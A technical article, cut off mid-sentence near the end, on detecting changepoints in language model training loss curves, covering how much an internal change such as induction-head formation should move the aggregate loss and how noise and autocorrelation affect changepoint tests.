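# Changepoint analysis of training loss curves

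## What a loss curve records and what counts as a changepoint

Changepoint analysis is the branch of statistics concerned with whether, and when, the rule generating a series of measurements changed. *Multiple Testing of Local Extrema for Detection of Structural Breaks* (He, Cheng and Zhao, 2023) lists patient monitoring and climate records among its typical uses. Training a neural network also produces such a series, because the training software logs the network's average prediction error at every step. The loss curve is a plot of that error against the step number. Nearly every training run already has one, so it is a natural first place to look for the moment when a network acquired a new internal mechanism. Its reliability for this purpose is harder to establish, because most loss curves are smooth for most of their length, and an irregularity can have causes unrelated to any new mechanism.

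### From many tokens to one number

A language model is a network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, start out random. At each training step, the software runs the network on a different batch of text and compares its probabilities with the tokens that actually came next. The software then calculates whether to raise or lower each parameter to reduce the error on that batch, and adjusts them all slightly.

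The error at a single token is the cross-entropy loss, -ln p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the token that came next. The loss is 0.105 when p is 0.9, 0.693 when p is 0.5, and 2.303 when p is 0.1. These values are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Some researchers use base-2 logarithms and report bits (one nat is about 1.44 bits), so comparing the size of a drop in two papers requires checking the unit.

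The value logged at a given step is the mean of these losses over all tokens in the batch, called the aggregate loss. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained most of their models for 250,000 steps on batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so each point on such a curve averages about 524,000 predictions. Their vocabulary had 50,257 tokens. A network that gave every token equal probability would have a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8 nats, and an untrained network starts near that loss. At a loss of 2.63 nats, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens is about 7 per cent. A slight improvement on every token and a large improvement on a few can lower the aggregate loss by the same amount.

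### Training loss and held-out loss

Training loss is measured on the batches the network trains on. Held-out loss, also called validation or test loss, is measured on text that the developers keep out of training. Kaplan and colleagues held out 660 million of their 22.9 billion tokens. Held-out loss better predicts how the network will do on new text, but each evaluation takes extra computation, so developers usually measure it at intervals, while they record training loss at every step.

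As long as no text repeats, training loss and validation loss measure nearly the same thing, because the software computes the loss on each batch before it trains the network on that batch. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, treat smoothed training loss as an unbiased estimate of test loss, provided the run uses fewer tokens than the corpus contains. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reports that smoothed training loss matched validation loss to roughly the sampling error of the validation loss, a standard deviation of 0.001 to 0.002. The levels do not always agree so well. In *Predictable Scale* (2025), the lowest smoothed training loss was 2.279 and the lowest validation loss was 2.038, although both occurred at the same learning rate and batch size. Splicing those two records together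 would create a jump of 0.24 where they meet.

Repeating data weakens the link between training loss and held-out loss. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, observe that pretraining, the long first phase of training on raw text, increasingly reuses data because the stock of human-written text grows more slowly than demand for it. A second epoch, or pass through the same data, does little harm. They estimate that its tokens are worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as fresh ones. Repeated tokens fall to half the value of fresh ones after roughly four to ten epochs, depending on the number of training tokens per parameter. Very heavy repetition can make held-out loss rise. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) describes two models trained on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text, whose held-out loss reached its minimum at about five epochs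 and had risen by 2.7 to 2.8 nats at epoch 32. Training loss can keep falling while this happens, because by then it partly reflects memorisation. A changepoint in one curve may therefore have no counterpart in the other, so a claim about a changepoint has to specify which loss it concerns.

### An illustrative curve

Loss usually falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly. Kaplan and colleagues found that, after an initial transient, the learning curves for all their model sizes fit a constant plus a power law in the (suitably adjusted) number of steps. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula of the same kind to the final losses of finished runs. Its constant term represents the entropy of natural text, the part of the loss that no predictor could remove. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) calls the loss above such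 a floor "reducible loss".

An invented curve of this family is convenient for worked numbers:

L(t) = 2 + 10 t^(-0.3)

Suppose the expected loss at step t is 2 + 10 t^(-0.3) nats, and each logged value carries independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 nats. In real runs, the noise at neighbouring steps is often correlated. The constants are round numbers and describe no particular run; Kaplan and colleagues fitted an exponent of about 0.76 for training steps. The expected loss is about 4.51 at step 100, 3.26 at step 1,000 and 2.63 at step 10,000. The slope is -3 t^(-1.3), or about -1.9 × 10^-5 nats per step at step 10,000. From there, the loss takes about 1,100 more steps to fall by 0.02 nats, one standard deviation of the noise, so the difference between two neighbouring logged values is almost entirely noise.

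### Jumps, kinks, bumps and spikes

A changepoint in a loss curve is a step where the formula that describes the curve, or the constants in that formula, change. For a series with no trend, the definition is simpler. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz, 2022) treats each observation as a signal plus noise, and places a changepoint where the signal changes from one constant value to another. That definition does not apply directly to a loss curve, because the level changes at every step of a healthy run. The slope also changes all the time. Between steps 10,000 and 20,000, the slope of the illustrative curve shrinks from -1.9 × 10^-5 to about -0.8 × 10^-5 while the same formula holds throughout.

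He and colleagues give a version for series with trends. Their signal is a chain of straight segments, each with an intercept c and a slope k. At the boundary v between segment 1 and segment 2, the gap between the two lines is

a = (c₂ - c₁) + (k₂ - k₁) v

If the level shift a is nonzero, the changepoint is a jump. If a is zero but the slopes differ, the lines meet at an angle and the changepoint is a kink. Unlike these straight segments, a loss curve bends, but the same distinction applies to a departure from a smooth trend.

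A bump is a stretch where the loss curve stops being convex. A convex falling curve gets steadily flatter, whereas in a bump the fall speeds up before slowing again. Despite the name, the loss need not rise during a bump, whereas in a spike it rises briefly and then recovers.

The table below applies each shape to the illustrative curve around step 10,000, without noise. The jump lowers the loss by 0.05 nats from that step on. The kink doubles the slope, so the loss falls by an extra 1.9 × 10^-5 nats per step. The bump lowers the loss by the same 0.05 nats gradually, along the S-shaped curve 0.05 / (1 + e^(-(t - 10,000)/200)). The spike adds 0.3 nats at step 10,000, and the excess then shrinks by a factor of e every 20 steps.

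| Loss in nats | Step 9,000 | Step 10,000 | Step 10,100 | Step 11,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.651 | 2.631 | 2.629 | 2.613 |
| Jump | 2.651 | 2.581 | 2.579 | 2.563 |
| Kink | 2.651 | 2.631 | 2.627 | 2.594 |
| Bump | 2.651 | 2.606 | 2.598 | 2.564 |
| Spike | 2.651 | 2.931 | 2.631 | 2.613 |

The jump immediately moves the loss by 2.5 times the standard deviation of the noise. The kink acts gradually. A hundred steps after the change, it has moved the loss by 0.002 nats, a tenth of that standard deviation, and it takes more than a thousand steps to move the loss by one full standard deviation. The bump ends at almost the same loss as the jump but takes a different path there. At the bump's centre, the loss falls at about 8.1 × 10^-5 nats per step, more than four times the undisturbed rate. In a log that kept only every 5,000th step, the bump would look like a jump. The spike is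 by far the largest of the four disturbances, but it is gone by step 11,000.

### Induction heads

The formation of induction heads is a recurring example of change inside a network. Most current language models are transformers, networks in which components called attention heads move information between positions in the text. A head compares a query computed at the current position with a key computed at each position up to that point, and copies information mainly from the positions where the two match.

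*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes induction heads, which complete repeated patterns. When the text has contained A B and A occurs again, the head finds the token that followed A last time and raises the probability of B. This works for any A and B, including random tokens, so a table of memorised word pairs would not account for it. The rule does not always improve predictions. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, where "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice, the prediction of the first "Mrs Potter" became worse over the period in which these heads formed.

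The mechanism normally takes two layers of attention. When the current token is the second A, the head has to find the position that holds B, which is identified by the A just before it. In a single layer, the key at B's position depends on B and its position, but not on the token before it. With two layers, a "previous token head" in the earlier layer writes the identity of the preceding token into each position. The induction head in the later layer can then match on the position preceded by A and copy B.

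*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves a lower bound on the size of a one-layer transformer that can solve the task. For sequences of n tokens, the product of the number of heads, the width of the vectors they handle and the bits of numerical precision must grow at least in proportion to n. With two layers, a fixed number of heads of fixed width is enough, and the precision need only grow like log n. The proof of the one-layer bound uses sequences in which some tokens encode k bits and the rest determine which bit is the correct answer. A single layer has to summarise the bits without regard to which one is needed, so the summary needs room for all k. A very large single layer could therefore solve the task on short sequences, though Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads never formed in their one-layer model. *What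 One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the two-layer result to patterns in which several preceding tokens must match.

The appearance of such a circuit is a structural change, meaning a change in how the network computes. Researchers establish structural changes with a measurement other than the aggregate loss. For induction heads, Olsson and colleagues use a prefix-matching score. They run the network on a repeated sequence of random tokens and score how strongly each head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time. Because the tokens are random, familiarity with common phrases cannot produce a high score.

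### A break in the curve and a change in the network

Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form during a visible bump in the training loss, but that does not mean every break marks new structure or every smooth stretch lacks it. Whether the rule generating the logged series changed is a statistical question, separate from the structural question of whether the network began to compute in a different way.

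A cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of the parameter adjustments, can bend the curve without any new circuit forming, and so can a switch to text that is easier to predict. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, points out that most transitions are too small to show as a bump in the aggregate loss, so a flat derivative is not evidence that none occurred. It adds that a mechanism may develop gradually while the ability it supports appears suddenly. In that case, even a genuine break in the curve may give the wrong date for the internal change.

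A detector's result falls into one of four categories. It is a hit if the detector reports a change that occurred, a miss if it fails to report one, a false alarm if it reports a change that did not occur, and a correct rejection if it reports nothing when nothing changed. Which category applies depends on what counts as a change for the question being studied.

| What happened in the run | Detector | Statistical question | Structural question |
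|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads form and the loss shows a bump | Alarm | Hit | Hit |
| The learning rate drops and the loss jumps, with no new circuit | Alarm | Hit | False alarm |
| Noise happens to produce a run of low values | Alarm | False alarm | False alarm |
| A circuit forms and shifts the loss by less than the noise can reveal | Silent | Miss | Miss |
| A circuit forms and the aggregate loss keeps to its old formula | Silent | Correct silence | Miss |
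| Nothing changes | Silent | Correct silence | Correct silence |

The two rows in which a circuit forms but the detector finds no changepoint describe hidden transitions, which are structural changes that leave no detectable mark in the aggregate loss. A more sensitive detector could recover the transition that leaves a small mark, but no analysis of the aggregate curve could recover the one that leaves no mark.

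Detectors rarely place a change at exactly the right step, so a detection counts as a hit if it falls within a set distance of the true change. In one illustration, He and colleagues allow 5 time points on either side. Most detectors also have a threshold. The test that Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz describe compares the data before and after every candidate step and reports a changepoint if the largest difference, suitably scaled, exceeds a chosen value. Raising that value reduces false alarms but increases misses.

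Filling in the structural column requires a measurement independent of the loss curve, such as the prefix-matching score, taken on checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training). The checkpoints also have to cover periods when the detector raised no alarm, because a researcher who inspects only those near alarms can find false alarms but not the changes the detector missed.

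## How large a mark an internal change should leave

Before running a test, a researcher can estimate how much an internal change should move the aggregate loss. The estimate depends on how many tokens the change affects, how much it lowers the loss on each one, and how quickly it happens. Many plausible changes would move the loss by much less than the step-to-step noise.

### Dilution

Suppose a new skill lowers the loss by d nats on a fraction f of tokens and does nothing to the rest. The aggregate loss then falls by

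ΔL = f × d

If the skill helps some tokens more than others, d is the average gain over the tokens it affects.

A widespread change might lower the loss by 1 nat on 30 per cent of tokens, reducing the average loss by 0.3 nats. On the illustrative curve, that is fifteen times the noise's standard deviation of 0.02 nats. Ordinary training from step 10,000 would need about 76,000 more steps to achieve the same reduction.

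A rare skill might lower the loss by 2 nats on one token in 10,000, making the correct answer more than seven times as probable on those tokens. The average loss would fall by only 0.0002 nats, which is a hundredth of the noise and about as much as it falls in 11 steps of ordinary training at step 10,000. In a batch of 524,000 tokens, the size Kaplan and colleagues used, only about 52 tokens would benefit. A skill's weight in the formula depends on how often it is needed in the training text, which may have little to do with how much the skill matters once people use the model.

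The loss on a token cannot fall below zero, so d cannot exceed the affected tokens' loss before the change. If the network already predicts a token with probability 0.9, the loss on that token can fall by at most 0.105 nats. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports the loss on each of about 10 million tokens for several sizes of Pythia, a family of openly released language models. Losses near zero were by far the most common, but tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, or about 3.5 to 7 nats, contributed most of the average. A large mark on the curve therefore requires a skill that helps with many tokens the network still predicts badly.

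### Cancellation

A change can also help some tokens and harm others. Suppose that the loss falls by 0.5 nats on 10 per cent of tokens and rises by 0.45 nats on another 10 per cent. The improvement lowers the average loss by 0.05 nats and the damage raises it by 0.045, so the aggregate loss falls by 0.005 nats, a quarter of the standard deviation of the noise. If the loss on the second group rose by 0.5 nats instead, the aggregate would not change, although the average loss on the first group would still fall by 0.5 nats.

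Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, give a formula for this effect. Let M be the mean size of the change per token, ignoring its sign, and let c be the share of that movement that cancels. Then

|ΔL| = M × (1 - c)

In the example, M is 0.095 nats and c is about 0.95, so the aggregate loss shows roughly a twentieth of the movement. This value of c is not extreme, because c rose from 0.5 to 0.95 early in training in the models Mircea and colleagues trained.

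### When a drop makes a bump

A change alters the shape of the loss curve only if it happens fast enough. A drop breaks the curve's convexity and makes a bump only if it accelerates sharply enough to overcome the flattening around it.

There is a mathematical reason to expect convex curves in simple cases. Barzilai, Shamir and Zamani (2025), in *Are Convex Optimization Curves Convex?*, study gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. If g(t) is the loss at time t, ∇ is its gradient with respect to the parameters and H is the matrix of second derivatives, then

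g′(t) = -‖∇‖² and g″(t) = 2 ∇ᵀH∇

When the loss is a convex function of the parameters, the second expression is never negative, so the loss curve is also convex. For gradient descent with finite steps, this result holds only up to a certain step size. Barzilai and colleagues found a range of larger step sizes for which the loss still falls at every step but the curve may not be convex.

A neural network's loss is not a convex function of its parameters, so bumps are possible. Under gradient flow, a bump means that the parameters are crossing a region where the loss surface gets steeper in the direction of descent. In practice, a rising learning rate can produce the same acceleration without such a region, because the loss falls faster for a given gradient.

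To find out how large a drop has to be, suppose that a transition lowers the loss along the S-shaped logistic curve

-D / (1 + e^(-(t - t₀)/s))

Here D is the total height of the drop, t₀ its centre and s its time constant. The middle 80 per cent of the drop takes about 4.4s steps. The drop's second derivative is most negative about 1.3s steps before the centre, where it equals -D/(6√3 s²), or about -0.096 D/s².

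The background pulls the other way. If the loss above its floor is R and falls as t^(-a), the second derivative of the background is a(a + 1)R/t². The transition makes a bump if its downward curvature is the larger of the two. Treating the background's curvature as constant over the transition, that requires

D > 10.4 a(a + 1) R (s/t)²

On the illustrative curve at step 10,000, a is 0.3 and R is 0.63 nats. If the time constant s is 500 steps, most of the drop takes about 2,200 steps, and its height D must exceed about 0.006 nats to make a bump. This minimum grows with the square of s, so halving s cuts it to a quarter. The widespread change of 0.3 nats would make a bump even with a time constant of 2,000 steps. The rare skill, which lowers the loss by 0.0002 nats, would need a time constant below about 90 steps.

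This condition does not account for noise. A drop of 0.007 nats with s = 500 breaks the convexity of the underlying curve, but it is about a third of the noise on a single logged value, and nobody would see it by eye.

### The choice of axis

Researchers often plot loss against the logarithm of the step number, which changes the condition. On that axis the second derivative of the background is a²R, and a transition with s = 500 at step 10,000 has a time constant of about 0.05. The smallest D that makes a bump becomes

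D > 10.4 a² R (s/t)²

or about 0.0015 nats. A drop of 0.003 nats would therefore be a bump on a logarithmic axis but not on an ordinary one, although the network and the data are the same. If the vertical axis shows the logarithm of the loss above its floor as well, the background becomes a straight line, and in the absence of noise any drop at all bends it into a bump. That last plot depends on knowing the floor. A claim that a curve has a bump is incomplete without the axes.

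Another possible horizontal axis is the sum of the learning rates used so far, which Liu and Gore (2026) call dynamic time in *Neural Scaling Universality*. The loss of four Pythia models fell towards its final level with exponents between 0.31 and 0.37 when measured against dynamic time. The illustrative exponent of 0.3 is close to that range, and using the measured exponents would raise the threshold for a bump by 4 to 30 per cent at the same R. However, Liu and Gore used at most 13 checkpoints per model, which is enough to fit a trend but too few to rule out narrow bumps between checkpoints.

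Replotting can also help to explain a drop that is already visible. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) examines abrupt improvements in masked language models, which learn to fill in blanked-out words. The paper considers whether the optimiser had only begun to take longer steps, so that ordinary progress took less time. It replots training against the size of the weights, their distance from their starting point and the length of the path they had travelled. The transition was abrupt on every axis, which counts against that explanation.

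### Many drops in succession

So far the background has been a smooth curve with one transition added, but it may itself consist of transitions. For example, the loss could be a sum of equal logistic drops, one every G steps, each with time constant s. When s is a tenth of G, the total is a staircase with flat stretches between the drops. When s is a quarter of G, the slope still varies by about 14 per cent either side of its average. When s is half of G, the slope varies by only about 0.2 per cent. The total is then hard to tell from a straight line, even though every transition still happens, because each one begins before the previous one has finished.

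Equal drops at equal intervals give a straight line, however, and real loss curves flatten. To produce a power law, later drops must be smaller, further apart, or both. The quantization model of Michaud and colleagues gives one reason why they might be. It supposes that prediction depends on a long list of separate skills, or "quanta", each of which a network either has or lacks. The network learns the most useful skills first, and the frequencies with which text calls for them follow a power law. The kth skill matters for a fraction of tokens

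p_k ∝ k^(-(α + 1))

where α is a positive constant. If every skill lowers the loss by the same d on the tokens that use it, learning skill k lowers the average by p_k × d, which is the dilution formula again. Adding up the skills still to come shows that, after n skills, the loss above its floor is proportional to n^(-α).

Michaud and colleagues turn this into a curve over time by suggesting that a skill needed half as often takes twice as many steps to learn. Learning n skills then takes time proportional to n^(α + 1), and the loss above its floor falls as t^(-α/(α + 1)). With α = 0.4, the exponent is about -0.29.

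"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tested the idea on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. In each subtask, the network had to say whether the sum of three particular bits, out of 100, was odd or even. The loss on each subtask stayed on a plateau and then dropped, while the average over all of them fell smoothly as a power law. Guessing gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and the dilution formula multiplies this by a subtask's share of the examples to give the drop in average loss when the network learns it. The most frequent subtask makes up about 35 per cent of examples, so learning it lowers the average loss by about 0.24 nats, while learning the hundredth most frequent lowers it by about 0.0004 nats.

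### Tokens that depend on several skills

Each example in that dataset needs only one skill. Michaud and colleagues call such examples monogenic, after traits that depend on a single gene, and call a token polygenic if several skills contribute to predicting it. When they compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens dropped at one size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. If their theory is right, most tokens in ordinary text are polygenic.

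The improvement on a polygenic token is spread over several transitions. If four skills each took 0.5 nats off its loss at different times, its loss curve could look gradual. Separating the aggregate loss into individual tokens would not expose those transitions. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) therefore also splits the loss on each example by the direction in which the parameters moved, and reports transitions that the ordinary loss hides.

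Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete. They had one training run at each model size, so some of the sharp drops in loss on single tokens could be noise. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that their model of learning usually treats skills as independent contributions that add up, and so leaves out how skills build on one another.

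Dependence between skills affects the size of the mark. If 500 skills worth 0.0002 nats each all wait for the same prerequisite and then arrive together, the loss falls by 0.1 nats, five times the noise. Rare skills could together produce a visible bump that none of them would produce alone. The model has nevertheless remained in use. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the one-skill-per-token version to training with limited unique text, where the size of the network and the amount of text both limit how many skills it can learn.

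### Ren and colleagues: deriving the transitions

The quantization model assumes that skills arrive abruptly. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, instead prove it for a simple network. A fixed "teacher" network gives the correct answer for every input, and a "student" network learns to reproduce it. The teacher computes

f(x) = a₁σ(v₁·x) + a₂σ(v₂·x) + … + a_Pσ(v_P·x)

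The input x is a list of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Each v is a direction in input space, at right angles to all the others, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Each term is one task, and its coefficient a is the task's strength.

The function σ must be even and have an information exponent above 2. The information exponent is the lowest degree that appears when σ is written as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a standard family for normally distributed inputs. When the exponent is high, a student neuron pointing in a random direction gets a very weak gradient towards any teacher direction. The student has two layers and starts with tiny weights. It trains by stochastic gradient descent on squared error, with a fresh example at every step.

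Progress on a task depends on q, the squared overlap between the direction of a student neuron and the teacher direction it will eventually match. When σ is the fourth Hermite polynomial and q is small, q grows at a rate of about 8aq². Starting from q₀, it follows

q(t) = q₀ / (1 - t/T), with T = 1/(8aq₀)

The overlap has only doubled by half of time T and grown tenfold by 90 per cent of T. Since q₀ is typically around 1/N, the overlap is still close to zero at that point for large N. The neuron then aligns comparatively quickly. Its contribution to the output grows only after it has aligned, so the loss stays nearly flat until about time T and then drops by an amount proportional to a². Stronger tasks have a smaller T, so they finish earlier.

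Ren and colleagues show that tasks hardly interfere with one another, although one student neuron could in principle drift towards several teacher directions. While the weights are tiny, the neurons barely affect one another, and once a neuron has matched a task, the error from that task disappears and no longer attracts other neurons. In the earlier *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) assumed this separation by representing each skill as a separate basis function.

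Ren and colleagues obtain a power law by making the strength of task p proportional to p^(-β), with β above 1/2. If all the neurons start with the same overlap, task p finishes at a time proportional to p^β and lowers the loss by an amount proportional to p^(-2β). Adding up the contributions of the tasks still unfinished at time t gives a loss proportional to t^(-(2β - 1)/β). The table shows the results for β = 0.8, the value in their simulations, assuming infinitely many tasks.

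| Task | Drop, as a share of the loss remaining before it | Wait for the next drop, as a share of the time elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 44% | 74% |
| 10th | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| 100th | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 1,000th | 0.06% | 0.08% |

The early drops would be obvious on any plot, and the late ones would look like a smooth line even if the transitions did not overlap. In the theory, each transition becomes narrower relative to its arrival time as N grows, so the curve is a staircase whose steps become too small to notice. Ren and colleagues describe the total loss in their simulations as smooth "towards the tail". Their theorem bounds the loss above and below by constant multiples of the same power law, apart from a small error. A staircase fits between those bounds, so the theorem does not rule out bumps.

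The smoothness of the total loss also depends on having many tasks with widely different strengths. If the strengths were similar, the transitions would bunch together. The student must also be wide enough, because with m neurons it can learn roughly m tasks before the loss levels off.

Unlike a transformer, this student does not process sequences, has no attention and has only two layers, and it is trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy. Every input involves every task, so f is always 1 and a task leaves a small mark only because its strength is low. In the quantization model, a skill leaves a small mark because it is seldom needed to predict text. The student's tasks are independent, while an induction head normally needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer. The model is proof that gradient descent can hide abrupt learning in a smooth total loss, but we cannot use it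 to work out the size or spacing of the transitions in a language model.

### Staggered learning in language models

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, looked for such transitions in real training runs. They tracked the loss on individual tokens across checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and fitted a single S-shaped curve to each token's history. The median drop was 0.815 (presumably in nats) and varied little between kinds of text, from 0.79 for English knowledge to 0.86 for code. The timing of the drops varied far more, with many early in training and a long tail of late ones.

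If d is similar everywhere, the slope of the aggregate loss depends mainly on how many tokens are changing at once. Wang and colleagues checked this by giving every token the same average drop and keeping only the measured times. The resulting slope closely matched that of the real loss curve. They also trained a small transformer on arithmetic problems of ten equally common difficulty levels. Its loss fell almost in a straight line, roughly as expected from equal drops at equal intervals.

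The method is biased towards finding one transition, because a single S-shaped curve can represent only one. A polygenic token with four modest improvements would appear as one broad drop. A drop on one token also doesn't establish a structural change, since many tokens may improve through gradual adjustments to mechanisms the network already has.

Liu and Gore propose another explanation of the power law that doesn't require a power-law distribution of skills. They trace the exponent of about one third to softmax, the function that converts a network's raw scores into probabilities. As predictions become confident, softmax makes the gradients shrink as a power law, so the loss falls as a power law too. They present this as a hypothesis that needs more testing, and suggest that both explanations may hold, with the statistics of the data setting the exponent early in training and softmax setting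 it later. Until someone establishes which explanation applies to a given stretch of training, a smooth power law there is not evidence for or against hidden transitions.

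## Preparing the curve: noise, correlation and trend

A changepoint test compares the size of a feature with the noise around it, so a wrong noise estimate can produce a false changepoint or hide a real one. Many tests also assume that the noise at one step is independent of the noise at the next, and that the series would be level if nothing had changed. Loss curves usually violate both assumptions. Before running a test, a researcher therefore has to choose a series, measure its noise, deal with spikes and remove the trend, and each choice can affect the result.

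### Choosing a series

Training loss is the denser series, but it is noisy because some batches are harder to predict than others. If the losses on individual tokens have a standard deviation of 3 nats, the average over a batch of 524,000 independent tokens has a standard deviation of about 0.004 nats, even when the network does not change. The real figure is higher because tokens from the same document tend to be easy or hard together.

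A fixed held-out set removes most of this variation from comparisons between checkpoints, because both checkpoints face the same tokens. Let σ be the standard deviation of the token losses, and ρ the correlation between the losses on the same token at two checkpoints. The difference between two averages over N tokens has variance

2σ²(1 - ρ)/N

If ρ is 0.995, the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.0004 nats. With two different batches it would be about 0.006 nats, fourteen times as large.

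A fixed set does not remove the variation caused by the parameters jittering from step to step, since each update is based on a single batch. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measured this variation in benchmark scores, using ten models of about a billion parameters with different starting values and data orders. Noise among the final checkpoints of a run correlated closely with the noise from changing the starting values (R² of 0.82) or the data order (0.86). One run can therefore give a rough idea of which benchmarks are noisy, although the result applies to benchmark scores, not loss.

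Most runs measure held-out loss too rarely to show the shape of a drop. If the middle 80 per cent of a drop takes 2,200 steps, evaluating every 1,000 steps gives only two or three measurements within it. Small models allow denser measurement. Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, tracked a text autoencoder's loss on fixed sentences and analysed it in windows of 512 logged values. In a large run, evaluating a small fixed set often may be more useful for finding changepoints than evaluating a large one rarely.

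Software that logs training loss every tenth step may record either that step's loss alone or the mean of the last ten. If the noise is independent from step to step, the mean has about a third of the standard deviation of a single step's loss. Recording single values further apart makes neighbouring points less correlated, but it discards the losses in between.

Even spacing in the logarithm of the step number creates unequal noise. Suppose a researcher averages the loss over bins that each span 1 per cent of the step number. The bin at step 1,000 holds 10 values and the bin at step 100,000 holds 1,000, so with independent noise the later average has a tenth of the standard deviation. A test that assumes equal noise would raise false alarms early in the run and miss changes late in it. Later bins also span more steps, so a drop lasting 2,200 steps covers 22 bins at step 10,000 but only about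 two at step 100,000.

### Estimating the noise

Quadrupling the batch size halves the part of the noise that comes from sampling tokens. It also makes the updates less erratic. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* approximates the loss surface as quadratic and finds that erratic updates raise the expected loss by about

η Tr(Σ)/4

where η is the learning rate and Tr(Σ) is the total variance of the gradient noise across all parameters. In its experiments, the ratio of this variance to the reducible loss depended on the schedule and the fraction of training completed, but hardly on the size of the model.

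The noise therefore changes during a run, and one estimate for the whole curve will be wrong for much of it. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) reports a related change in a one-billion-parameter model, whose critical batch size, beyond which larger batches bring diminishing returns, grew during training. The paper also estimates the gradient noise directly by comparing gradients from batches of 1 and 64 sequences. The expected squared length of a batch's gradient equals the squared length of the true gradient plus a noise term inversely proportional to batch size, so two batch sizes are enough to separate the two terms.

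The noise in the loss itself is easiest to estimate from differences between neighbouring values, because the trend barely moves in one step. If the noise is independent with variance σ², first differences have variance 2σ², second differences 6σ² and third differences 20σ² (Shoeb, Tanvin and colleagues, 2026, *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics*). First differences of the illustrative curve are already almost entirely noise at step 10,000, so higher-order differences are unnecessary.

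Spikes would inflate an ordinary standard deviation. The median absolute deviation, or MAD, is the median distance of the values from their median, so a few extreme differences hardly affect it. For normally distributed noise, the standard deviation is 1.48 times the MAD, so σ is 1.48 times the MAD of the first differences, divided by √2.

That last step fails if neighbouring values are correlated. Suppose the noise has correlation r^k between values k steps apart, as in a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1). The variance of a first difference is then 2σ²(1 - r). At r = 0.9, an estimate that assumes independence gives less than a third of the true standard deviation.

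Romano, Rigaill and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise*, solve this by using differences at several lags. Their model adds AR(1) noise to a mean that drifts as a random walk, meaning that it takes a small random step each time. The difference between values k steps apart has variance

2σ²(1 - r^k) + kω²

where ω² is the variance of one random step. The first term levels off as k grows and the second keeps growing, so fitting the formula to MAD estimates at many lags can separate them. Romano and colleagues used lags up to 15 in their simulations. Noise that stays correlated for hundreds of steps would need longer lags. They also warn that the separation becomes unreliable when the random steps are large, because a wandering mean and a constant mean with highly correlated noise then produce similar data.

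### What correlation does to an average

Changepoint tests gain their power by averaging many noisy values before and after a candidate step. Correlation makes those averages less precise than they look. With AR(1) noise, the variance of an average of n values, for large n, is about

(σ²/n)(1 + 2r + 2r² + 2r³ + …) = (σ²/n)(1 + r)/(1 - r)

The 1 in the bracket accounts for each value's own variance, and the later terms account for neighbouring values that deviate in the same direction. The table applies the formula to 10,000 logged values. Its last column gives the false-alarm rate of a test of whether the average residual is zero, when the test is designed for a 5 per cent rate but ignores correlation.

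| Correlation r | Variance multiplied by | Equivalent number of independent values | Actual false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3,333 | 26% |
| 0.9 | 19 | 526 | 65% |
| 0.99 | 199 | 50 | 89% |

Nearby values in a loss curve are correlated because the parameters change only slightly at each step. A run whose loss is higher than expected therefore tends to stay that way for a while. *Scaling Collapse* relies on this persistence when it divides each curve by its own final loss, which cancels much of the fluctuation that the end of the run shares with earlier steps.

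Training loss can wander slowly even when the correlation between neighbouring values is low. Suppose the loss contains independent batch noise of 0.02 nats and a slow component of 0.005 nats whose own correlation is 0.999. The correlation between neighbouring logged values is only 0.06, so the formula would raise the variance by about an eighth. But the standard error of an average over 10,000 steps is about ten times what the formula gives, because averaging reduces the batch noise much more than the slow component. Averaging the residuals over blocks of 10, 100 and 1,000 steps can help reveal such a component. If the noise is independent, the variance of the block averages falls tenfold with each increase in block size.

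Romano and colleagues applied a standard method, which assumes independent noise around a constant mean, to about 4,000 measurements of rock made down a borehole, and it reported far too many changes. In their simulations, requiring more evidence for each changepoint compensated surprisingly well for correlation up to about 0.5, but not for much higher values.

### Smoothed dashboard curves

The software that displays loss curves often offers exponential smoothing, which replaces each value by a weighted average of itself and the previous smoothed value:

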